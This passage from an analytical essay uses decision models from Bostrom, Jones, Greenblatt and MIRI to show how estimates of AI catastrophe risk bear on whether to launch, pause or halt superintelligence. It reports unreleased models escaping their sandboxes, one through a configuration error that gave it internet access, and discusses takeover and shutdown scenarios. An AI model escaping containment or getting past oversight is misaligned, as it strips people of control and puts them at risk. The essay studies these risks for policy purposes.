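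The mathematical rule behind this, according to Heller and Nehama, is that a population grows fastest in the long run if its members maximize their average number of offspring when risks are separate (a linear utility) and the average logarithm of that number when risks are shared (a logarithmic utility). The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid any chance of extinction, whatever the benefits, and the break-even risk would be zero.

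But this rule can't choose between launching and not launching, because both leave some chance of extinction and so both get a value of minus infinity. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which people have no obligation to maximize. The biological claim has exceptions too. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, find that, under some conditions, shared risk to fertility at young ages makes a population grow faster. This exception doesn't apply to an event that kills people of every age.

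A better reason to fear extinction more is that it leaves nobody to rebuild. If 800 million people died, the population would recover in about 11 years at 1% growth a year. The grief of the 7.2 billion survivors is a reason to fear those deaths more than extinction. It could be decisive for someone who places no value on humanity continuing, but for anyone else it seems minor by comparison.

The effect on the break-even risk can be large. Bostrom's 61% implies that a successful launch is worth about 2.56 times what existing people can expect without it. Suppose that humanity's continuation is worth a further F on the same scale, with or without superintelligence. Then S = 1 + F, G = 2.56 + F, and

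p* = 1.56/(2.56 + F).

If F is 1, the break-even risk falls from 61% to 44%. It falls to 12% if F is 10, and to 1.5% if F is 100. So someone could accept everything Bostrom assumes about existing people and still refuse a 20% risk, because they care about humanity continuing after those people die.

Growiec and Prettner instead say that giving extinction extra weight would simply add to the discount rate, which they vary anyway. That makes sense for a risk that recurs every year, but it doesn't work well for a single gamble. In their results at γ = 1.5, a higher discount rate generally raises the acceptable immediate risk, whereas a stronger aversion to extinction should lower it.

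### Counting people who may never exist

Most of the people whom extinction would affect haven't been born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if advanced technology allowed humanity to settle other star systems. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should put safety ahead of speed, even though every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible good lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, ten million years is 1% of it.

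This reasoning takes the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, so a temporary delay loses very little but never launching may lose a great deal. Suppose a society could launch today, or wait 200 years and launch with a 2% risk. Two hundred years is only 0.00002% of a billion years, so the society should launch today only if the risk of doing so is below about 2%. If the alternative is instead never to launch, and humanity would then achieve only a thousandth of what it otherwise could, S/G is 0.001 and the break-even risk is 99.9%.

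That second figure holds only if people could never settle other star systems without superintelligence. If they could, we would lose much less even by permanently refusing to build it. Few people seem to want a permanent refusal. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.

On the impersonal view, a 200-year wait is almost as good as launching now, but for people alive today it is as bad as never launching, because they will all be dead by then. Bostrom could defend delays of millions of years in 2003 and a quick launch in 2026 because he argued from the impersonal view in the first paper and from the interests of people alive today in the second.

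One reply to *Astronomical Waste* is that possible people don't count, because someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything. This avoids some unwelcome results of adding up everyone's well-being. The best known is the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion": a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Maximizing average well-being also avoids that result, but Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI with this goal would prefer a small population and might achieve it through "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

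A difficulty with this reply is that if possible people don't count at all, the fact that a child would live in constant agony is no reason not to create that child. Counting bad lives but not good ones avoids this, but then the difference has to be explained. Giving possible people a little weight may not change much. If the future could contain a trillion times as many people as are alive today, and each counts for a millionth as much as an existing person, together they still count for a million times as much as everyone alive today.

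A different reply accepts that future people matter but doubts that there will be so many of them. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and a century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future, V, is then

V = (1 − r)(v + V), so V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of one in six per century, V is worth five centuries. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk adds 0.01 × (v + V), or 0.06v, which is about six years of civilization, far less than ten million. Removing all of this century's risk would add exactly v, whatever r is, because a higher r also means a shorter future to save.

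Bostrom's argument therefore requires the risk to become extremely low at some point. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk per century would have to be about one in ten million. The risk might fall that far if superintelligence, or colonies around many stars, made extinction almost impossible. But someone who expects dangerous new technologies to keep appearing has little reason to expect such a fall. A long future is also valuable only if it is good, so anyone who expects it to contain as much misery as happiness would see much less reason to protect it.

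### The danger of not launching

A long delay also has to be safe, and Bostrom argues that it would not be, because the world without superintelligence faces existential risks that he expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. Growiec and Prettner cite two estimates that give some idea of the size of these risks. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI, which leaves 2% for everything else. Toby Ord's estimate is one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI, which leaves 6.7%. The Metaculus figure may be too low, because forecasters who predict survival can never lose points for being wrong about extinction.

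To see how this affects a launch, take G = 100 and S = 95, so that the break-even risk is 5% if there are no other dangers. Let b be the background risk without superintelligence, and let h be the share of it that a successful launch removes. Both futures now have to survive whatever background risk remains, and

p* = 1 − (1 − b)S / ((1 − (1 − h)b)G).

| Background risk | Success removes none of it | Success removes half | Success removes all |
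|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 6.7% | 5% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.6% | 24% |

Background risk that superintelligence wouldn't remove makes no difference, because it lowers the value of both futures by the same proportion. With Ord's figure, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should launch if superintelligence would end all the other dangers, but not if it would end only half of them. They should also subtract from b any risk that vaccines, arms control or more limited AI could remove without superintelligence.

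Even a modest background risk adds up over long periods. At 6.7% per century, humanity has an even chance of surviving a thousand years. If the risk never falls, extinction is eventually certain, and someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should at some point take any gamble that offers a chance of escaping that risk. The case for refusing forever therefore depends on believing that people can make the world much safer by other means.

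Background extinction risk matters much less on the person-affecting view, because ordinary death is a far bigger threat to people alive today. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left to live, which implies a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 36 times the yearly background risk from Ord's 6.7% per century.

A rival's launch is another danger of holding back, but it doesn't change the break-even risk if the rival's system would be just as risky and just as beneficial. Suppose that if one country holds back, a rival will launch with probability q. Holding back is then worth (1 − q)S + q(1 − p)G, and launching is worth (1 − p)G. Subtracting q(1 − p)G from both and dividing by 1 − q leaves the original comparison between S and (1 − p)G.

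The rival does matter if its system would be more dangerous. With G = 100 and S = 95, a country whose own system carries a 10% risk should hold back if it has no rival, because holding back is worth 95 and launching is worth 90. If there is an even chance that a rival will launch a system with a 20% risk, holding back is worth only 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5, so the country should launch. Two governments could both reach this conclusion if each thinks the other is more careless, although at most one of them can be right about that.

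### When a few people decide for everyone

Break-even figures for a benevolent planner may be a poor guide to what happens, because no such planner is in charge. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think that these people's careers and public statements suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If the public's γ is 1.5 and an AI company's chief executive has a γ of 1, Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk is 0.28% for the public and 45% for the executive. The executive would therefore launch at a 10% risk, which almost everyone exposed to it would refuse.

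Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given estimates of roughly 10–25% while continuing to build. Low risk aversion could explain this, but an executive as cautious as anyone else might also continue, believing that competitors would otherwise build something worse. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, finds a similar puzzle among governments. Standard investment theory predicts that they would wait under such extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan models this as a race in which each side tries to act before the other.

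In Jones's model, wealth alone should make executives more careful, because rich people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from growth. But Jones assumes the same growth for everyone, whereas Bostrom notes that the people directly involved in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Everyone else would share the risk of death without receiving those extra benefits.

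A leader who counts only their own survival may accept even more risk. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of dying in a war or a coup if they don't launch, and a successful launch would make them safe. Launching improves the ruler's chance of survival as long as the risk is below 30%. Someone in a distant country, who has only a 3% chance of dying in the same conflict, should want the ruler to launch only if the risk is below 3%. At a 10% risk, the launch raises the ruler's chance of survival from 70% to 90% and lowers the other person's from 97% to 90%.

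When competing developers can each launch on their own, the one willing to accept the most risk determines how high the risk is at the first launch. If the highest risks that five developers would accept are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the fifth will launch as soon as the risk falls below 30%, unless the other four can stop it.

When a single body controls the decision, the error could instead be waiting too long. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have good reason to wait for decades. After those decades, new people would be in charge, with their own reasons to wait. Each group could be acting sensibly for itself, while old and sick people who would have taken the risk died during the delay.

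## How the level of risk sets the value of a pause

Whether to wait for a safer launch depends on how fast the risk falls during the wait and what people lose by waiting. The go/no-go rule leaves out both, because it compares launching now with never launching. A pause is worth extending as long as another year reduces the risk by enough to outweigh what people lose during that year. If safety work removes a given share of the risk each year, a year of work removes more risk when the risk is high, so people with different estimates of p should want pauses of different lengths.

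### When to stop waiting

Bostrom calculates the best length of a pause for people who already exist. He assumes, as in his go/no-go calculation, that their yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. He also assumes that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fraction r each year.

Imagine that the risk is now p and someone is deciding whether to wait another year. Waiting lowers the risk by rp, and since success is worth 1/m₁ years of life, this is worth rp/m₁. They also get one more year of ordinary life. But there is a chance m₀ that they die before the launch and lose what it would have given them, which is (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. The gains and the loss are equal when

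rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

r·p = m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

As long as the left side is larger, waiting is better. Solving for p gives the launch point, the risk at which it is best to stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If r is 10% a year, the launch point is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. A risk that starts at 5% is already below the launch point, so there is no reason to wait. If r is 50% a year, the launch point is about 4.6%, and even a risk that starts at 5% justifies waiting a couple of months.

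In this formula r is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment, so Bostrom converts the yearly fall in risk to such a rate. The conversion makes little difference when progress is slow. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the launch point is 18.6%, and his table gives a wait of 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%. If the risk halves every year, the launch point is 3.4% with the conversion and 4.6% without it.

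The next table uses the fall in risk over a whole year. Bostrom gives the waits for every row except the 10% row. That row and the second column follow from his formula.

| Starting risk | Smallest yearly fall that justifies waiting | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if the risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | None | None |
| 5% | 37% | None | 7 months |
| 10% | 20% | None | 1.6 years |
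| 20% | 9% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 2.3% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 0.5% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People who agree about everything except p can therefore disagree about whether the same pause helps. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and a government proposes a pause of 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the pause raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If it starts at 5%, the pause lowers life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,095. The pause raises life expectancy only if the starting risk is above 29%.

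Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch than moderate progress does. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is zero, because deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety. The best wait is about 14 years if the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year, and less than two years if it falls by 90% a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

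All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured r for superintelligence, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact figures. At least one of them seems to be a mistake. For a risk that falls by 1% a year, his table gives a wait of 14.3 years whether the risk starts at 80% or 95%, but his formula gives 31 years when it starts at 95%.

### What a year of waiting costs

More seriously, m₀ = 1/40 exaggerates how many people would die during a short pause, because it implies that 2.5% of the population dies each year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion people. Both figures can be right, because most people have decades left to live, but only the second measures deaths during a short pause now. Using it for m₀ puts the launch point at 6–7% when r is 10%, though the launch point would rise as today's population ages.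 With this lower m₀, someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait a few years instead of launching immediately.

Being able to wait also changes what the high go/no-go figures mean. With r = 0, the launch point is 1 − m₁/m₀, which is the familiar 97%. The next table keeps m₀ at 1/40 and shows what happens when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| How existing people value later years | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Launch point if the risk falls 10% a year |
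|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | 72% | 25% |
| The same, and extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | About 21% |

On the assumptions in the last row, launching at a 50% risk is better than never launching, but waiting 8.4 years and launching at 21% is better still. With a 3% discount rate, the launch point can't rise above 34% however good life after success would be, because a better outcome is also a stronger reason to make sure of getting it.

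Discounting can also produce very long waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's calculations is zero when all years count equally but 142 years at a 3% discount rate. Nearly everyone alive today would die before that launch, so for them the wait amounts to never launching.

The cost of waiting looks completely different to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. Binder's 2021 model assumes that humanity faces a yearly extinction risk b until it builds an aligned superintelligence, which then removes the danger for good. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a successful launch is greater than b. With a launch risk that falls at rate r, the two are equal when

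rp/(1 − p) = b, so p = b/(b + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with humanity's yearly extinction risk in place of each person's yearly chance of dying, and with no danger left after success. In Binder's example, b is 0.1% and r is 10%, so the launch point is about 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait about 23 years under this rule, but should launch now under Bostrom's. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and cared only about avoiding that, would launch when the risk reached 9%.

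On either rule, when r is 10% and the starting risk is above the launch point, each doubling of that risk adds about seven years to the best wait. An error of a few percentage points in p therefore changes the best wait much more when p is near 5% than when it is near 80%.

### A pause in Jones's model

In Jones's model, a planner decides how many years to run a risky AI. Tom Houlden (2024) extends the model by asking whether the planner should pause before starting. In his example, AI raises growth to 30% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

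The pause improves total welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In some other cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4% because everyone has to wait longer for growth.

The value of a safety pause depends on the total risk that the planner would otherwise take. A more risk-averse planner therefore gains less from a pause, because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. In Jones's simplest version, with the same growth and risk, a planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for five years and accepts a total risk of about 5%. A planner with γ = 1 runs it for 80 years and accepts 55%. If both keep to those times, cutting the annual risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by half a percentage point in the first case and nearly four points in the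 second.

Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. He originally found that a planner should pause only if safety improves quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate is low. In August 2025 he disclosed an error in the code that produced the table of these results. The code chose pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but didn't check whether very different lengths were better still. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table misses, but he did not update the table, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate the case for pausing.

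Houlden also warns that a pause by itself is unlikely to make AI safer. In all these models, r stands for the results of safety work, so r is close to zero if nobody does that work during the pause.

### Pausing after the system exists

Safety research may go much faster once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, since they could test the system under controlled conditions and use it in their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would then slow.

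In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year. The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk. Before the system existed, researchers reducing the risk by 5% a year would need almost 13 years to remove as much. So a short pause late in development could be worth more than a much longer one now.

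The best pause in this scenario is zero if the risk is 1% when the system becomes available, three and a half months if it is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. These lengths match the points at which progress slows. Advisers who put the risk at 20% and 50% would therefore recommend the same pause, but an adviser who put it at 5% would recommend a shorter pause.

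Their estimates of p can also determine whether they should want AI development to speed up or slow down. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk falls by 5% a year until then, and developers could build it sooner. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, Bostrom's best plan is to build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than by default. At 80% the best launch date is 2.2 years later than the default, and at 95% it is five years later.

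The advice to hurry assumes that a developer who reaches the capability first will stop there, and that the system is harmless until its launch. Competition makes the first assumption doubtful. The second looks weak because unreleased OpenAI models got out of their restricted environments in 2026. If a system can cause a catastrophe while researchers are still testing it, some of the risk comes before the pause can help, and safety work done in advance is worth more than Bostrom's calculation implies.

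The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate. If nearly superintelligent AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality around that time is more likely than a sudden fall, since medical advances take years to reach most people.

### How a pause can do harm

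Even if a pause would be worthwhile in principle, governments or companies might manage it badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or, if national security work is exempt, into military projects. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving while training is on hold, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also turn into a permanent ban.

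Some of these dangers lower r. Suppose a year's pause cuts the risk by a tenth if it is well run and raises it by a tenth if it is badly run. With a one in four chance of a badly run pause, the average reduction is 5%, and the launch point rises from 19% to 32%. Someone who puts the risk at 25% should then oppose a pause they would otherwise have supported. If a bad pause is as likely as a good one, the average reduction is zero, and a pause is not worthwhile at any level of risk.

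The value of a pause therefore depends partly on who imposes it. Bostrom thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new enforcement powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium or an open-ended international halt could last longer, though he thinks either would be more likely to outlast its usefulness.

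### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026. The August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

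Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an extra year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It continued smaller-scale research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The company had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

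Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. The article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that Amodei wants a similar wait of about 60–90 days at first, which regulators could extend. Such a wait resembles Bostrom's short pause after the capability exists, but it restricts only one use of the model and not its release. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring developers to prove their safeguards before moving to each new level.

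### Whether these decisions needed a probability

In these news reports, neither company justifies a pause by citing p, the overall probability of catastrophe. Critics of using p could take this as evidence that it isn't needed, and they have a good case when it comes to the shortest pauses. A company that finds a security flaw can weigh the drawbacks of stopping for 11 days against the danger of leaving the flaw unfixed, without estimating how likely AI is to cause disaster in other ways.

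The same reasoning partly applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. Suppose the delay postpones superintelligence by the full six weeks. On Bostrom's assumptions, it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 0.25 percentage points when p is 10%, or 0.14 points when p is 50%. These thresholds are close, so anyone who knew how many points the delay would remove could decide with only a rough idea of p.

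But it is hard to see how anyone would know that. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is moving over a hundred more employees to safety-related work. An engineer might guess what share of the danger such efforts remove, and then the level of risk matters a lot. To justify a six-week pause, they must remove at least 28% of the danger if p is 1%, 2.5% if p is 10%, and 0.3% if p is 50%.

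For longer delays, p matters even more. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile on Bostrom's assumptions only if p is above 21%. If the risk halves every year, p needs to be above 6%. On Binder's rule, with a 10% yearly fall, about 1% is enough. Executives who call for an extra year or two may not mention a probability, but their position makes sense only if p is above a threshold like these. The heads of the leading companies have given estimates of roughly 10–25%. On Bostrom's assumptions, with a 10% yearly fall, a two-year delay is worthwhile if p is 25% but not if it is 10%.

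A company can wait for incidents instead of estimating the risk only if a catastrophe would give some warning. An escape that the company notices and contains is a useful signal to stop. But someone who thinks the first serious failure could be catastrophic needs a reason to pause before it happens, and that reason has to be an estimate of the risk, even if they express it only as "too high".

Deciding when to end a pause raises the same problem. UA.News reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Two executives could agree about every flaw the company has fixed and still disagree about whether to resume, because one thinks the remaining risk is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%.

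## Choosing between a halt and careful development

Unlike a pause, a halt lasts until developers have met stated safety conditions, which could take decades. The main alternative is careful development, which means continuing to build more capable AI while spending time and money making it safer. One participant in an online discussion of P(doom) wrote that they would take "very very different actions" if their estimate were below 20%, because the bottlenecks would be different. If that is right, an optimist and a pessimist should follow different strategies, not just put different amounts of effort into the same one.

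*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* is called a playbook rather than a plan because its author thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort. To the author, a plan implies that we will almost certainly fail unless we achieve several things that wouldn't happen by default. The playbook lists measures that each improve the odds, such as alignment research and better information security.

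Suppose survival requires three independent achievements, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all three is 0.1%, so the risk is 99.9%, and making one of them certain still leaves a risk of 99%. Because separate improvements achieve very little in this case, people may do better to avoid the danger altogether. Every improvement helps, however, if any one of three independent safeguards would be enough. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 12.5%, and improving any one of them to 75% cuts that risk in half.

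### Three strategies compared

An example with invented numbers shows how the best strategy can change with the risk. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

- Unrestrained development carries the full risk p, so it is worth 100 − 100p.
- Careful development halves the risk but costs 2, so it is worth 98 − 50p.
- A halt leaves a risk of 1%, whatever p is, and costs 10, so it is worth 89.

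Unrestrained development is best if p is below 4%, careful development is best between 4% and 18%, and a halt is best above 18%. The last column of the table shows what happens if careful development removes 90% of the risk instead of half.

| Risk if unrestrained | Unrestrained development | Careful development (halves the risk) | Halt | Careful development (removes 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 97 | 89 | 97.8 |
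| 10% | 90 | 93 | 89 | 97 |
| 30% | 70 | 83 | 89 | 95 |
| 60% | 40 | 68 | 89 | 92 |
| 95% | 5 | 50.5 | 89 | 88.5 |

With the more effective safety work, a halt is best only if the risk is above 90%. In general, if careful development removes a share s of the risk, a halt is better than careful development when

p > 9%/(1 − s).

Two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 30% should therefore disagree about a halt if one thinks careful development would remove half the risk and the other thinks it would remove 90%. If careful development would remove less than about 18% of the risk, it is never the best option, and the choice is between unrestrained development and a halt.

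In practice, p and s are probably related. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will usually put the risk high and doubt that careful work would reduce it much. Their P(doom) then predicts their strategy better than we would expect from the formula alone, because we can partly infer s from it.

The loss from a halt matters just as much. On the impersonal view, a few decades of delay are almost no loss. If we set both losses to zero, a halt is better than careful development when the probability of catastrophe is above 2% if careful work halves the risk, and above 10% if it removes nine tenths of the risk. But a halt of several decades would deprive many people alive today of their chance of a much longer life. If we set that loss at 50 instead of 10, and careful work halved the risk, a halt would be better only above 98%.

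### The case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares a halt with three other ways the world might handle advanced AI. In the first, a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide. In the second, "light-touch", private companies continue with little government intervention, roughly as they do today. In the third, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

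Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each scenario as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful values or regime locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt has the lowest rating, or ties for it, in every column. Anyone who accepts these ratings can rank the scenarios by safety without a value for p, but needs one to decide whether the extra safety outweighs the halt's drawbacks. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI, but they consider the risk in the other scenarios unacceptable.

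The post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that, on Barnett and Scher's account, a halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for a US national project, including keeping the lead, avoiding war and building aligned AI. If the project had an independent 80% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have a 21% chance of meeting all seven. But a halt needs fewer conditions partly because it postpones some of the work. They call a halt "not a complete strategy", since people might still want to build superintelligence afterwards and would then have to align it.

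In an appendix, they list the assumptions that would change their plans if wrong. The overall probability of catastrophe is not on the list. The assumptions include that alignment is hard, that countries could agree on a halt and enforce it, and that the other strategies are hard to make much safer. In the toy example, this last assumption means s is low.

However, a low s isn't enough to justify a halt at every level of risk. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, calls preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution", even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. With the toy costs, a halt is the wrong choice at 10% however ineffective careful work is, because even unrestrained development is worth 90, more than a halt. Someone who wants a halt at 10% must think a halt would cost less than 10, that extinction is worse than the example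 assumes, or that no benefit could justify such a risk.

Barnett and Scher also make a more modest proposal that doesn't require a high p. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" before deciding whether to use it. This would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and favours careful development might support this, because later evidence could raise their estimate enough that they would want a halt. They would still have to weigh the cost of building it and the danger that a government might abuse it, which Barnett and Scher acknowledge.

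### Continuing with safeguards

People who prefer careful development don't necessarily think the current path is safe. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes strategies that require different amounts of political will. Plan A is a strong international agreement that allows about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. In Plan D, the company's leaders mostly don't cooperate, and a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

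Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E, the plan with the least political will. He has since said that the reduction from D to A would be smaller. These estimates show that someone can think the default is very dangerous and still not want a halt. Going from 45% to 7% removes about 84% of the risk. If Plan A gave up only 2 in value, as careful development does in the toy example, it would be worth 91, slightly more than the halt's 89. If it gave up more than 4, the halt would be better.

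Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D. Someone inside an AI company can't choose an international agreement that governments haven't made. For that person, the level of risk matters less than how much cooperation they can expect.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, developed Plan A into a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

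*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also considers a complete shutdown, called Plan S. It is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, arguing that a shutdown would be hard to win support for and unstable over time. The toy example shows how much stability matters. Suppose the risk is 40%, careful development would halve it, and a failed halt would be followed by unrestrained development. Careful development is worth 78, a successful halt 89, and a failed halt 50. The halt is the better choice only if its chance of failing is below 28%. But Plan A would also need the United States and China to keep an agreement for many years, so a fair comparison has to include the chance that Plan A collapses.

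Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he prefers Plan S. He expects that people who work with AI systems on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen. But he sees some chance that Plan A would produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

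Both sides think the default path is extremely dangerous, so a more precise estimate of its risk wouldn't resolve much of their disagreement. They disagree more about whether researchers would notice that alignment was failing, and whether anyone would then stop.

A company could also plan to change course if careful development fails. In a procedure described on Anthropic's alignment science blog, developers audit a model repeatedly during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they undo part of the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

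Suppose the risk is 40%, and careful work has an even chance of removing either 90% of it or only half. Careful development is worth 94 in the first case and 78 in the second, for an average of 86. An immediate halt is worth 89. If developers try careful work first and halt if it removes only half the risk, the late halt is worth 87, because the attempt itself takes away 2. This strategy averages 90.5, the best of the three. But if developers have an even chance of missing a failure and carrying on, the average falls to about 88, and an immediate halt is better. Soares's doubts about human judgment could therefore be enough to favor an immediate halt, even for someone who is fairly hopeful about alignment.

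### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-step argument for doom: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these steps must fail. The paper describes two ways each step could fail and argues that each of the four calls for a different response.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | Response |
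|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Rapid progress and heavy investment | Work on less drastic harms |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | Countries and companies are racing | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
| Alignment | AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | AI and humans compete for resources and control | Fund alignment research and cooperate with AI systems |
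| Oversight | People can detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Build tools for monitoring and shutdown |

Efforts to halt AI development can conflict with efforts to make it safer. In one scenario described by Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, since a visible disaster might have led to a ban. Someone who relies mainly on a ban may therefore prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring a licence before release, while someone who trusts oversight would want to prevent the accident.

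They don't claim that people should let any particular accident happen, and they note that a near-accident might be enough to produce a ban. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give this some support, since they followed escapes that caused no harm on that scale. But those pauses were short, and a ban would have to last for thousands of years to save humanity in the authors' sense.

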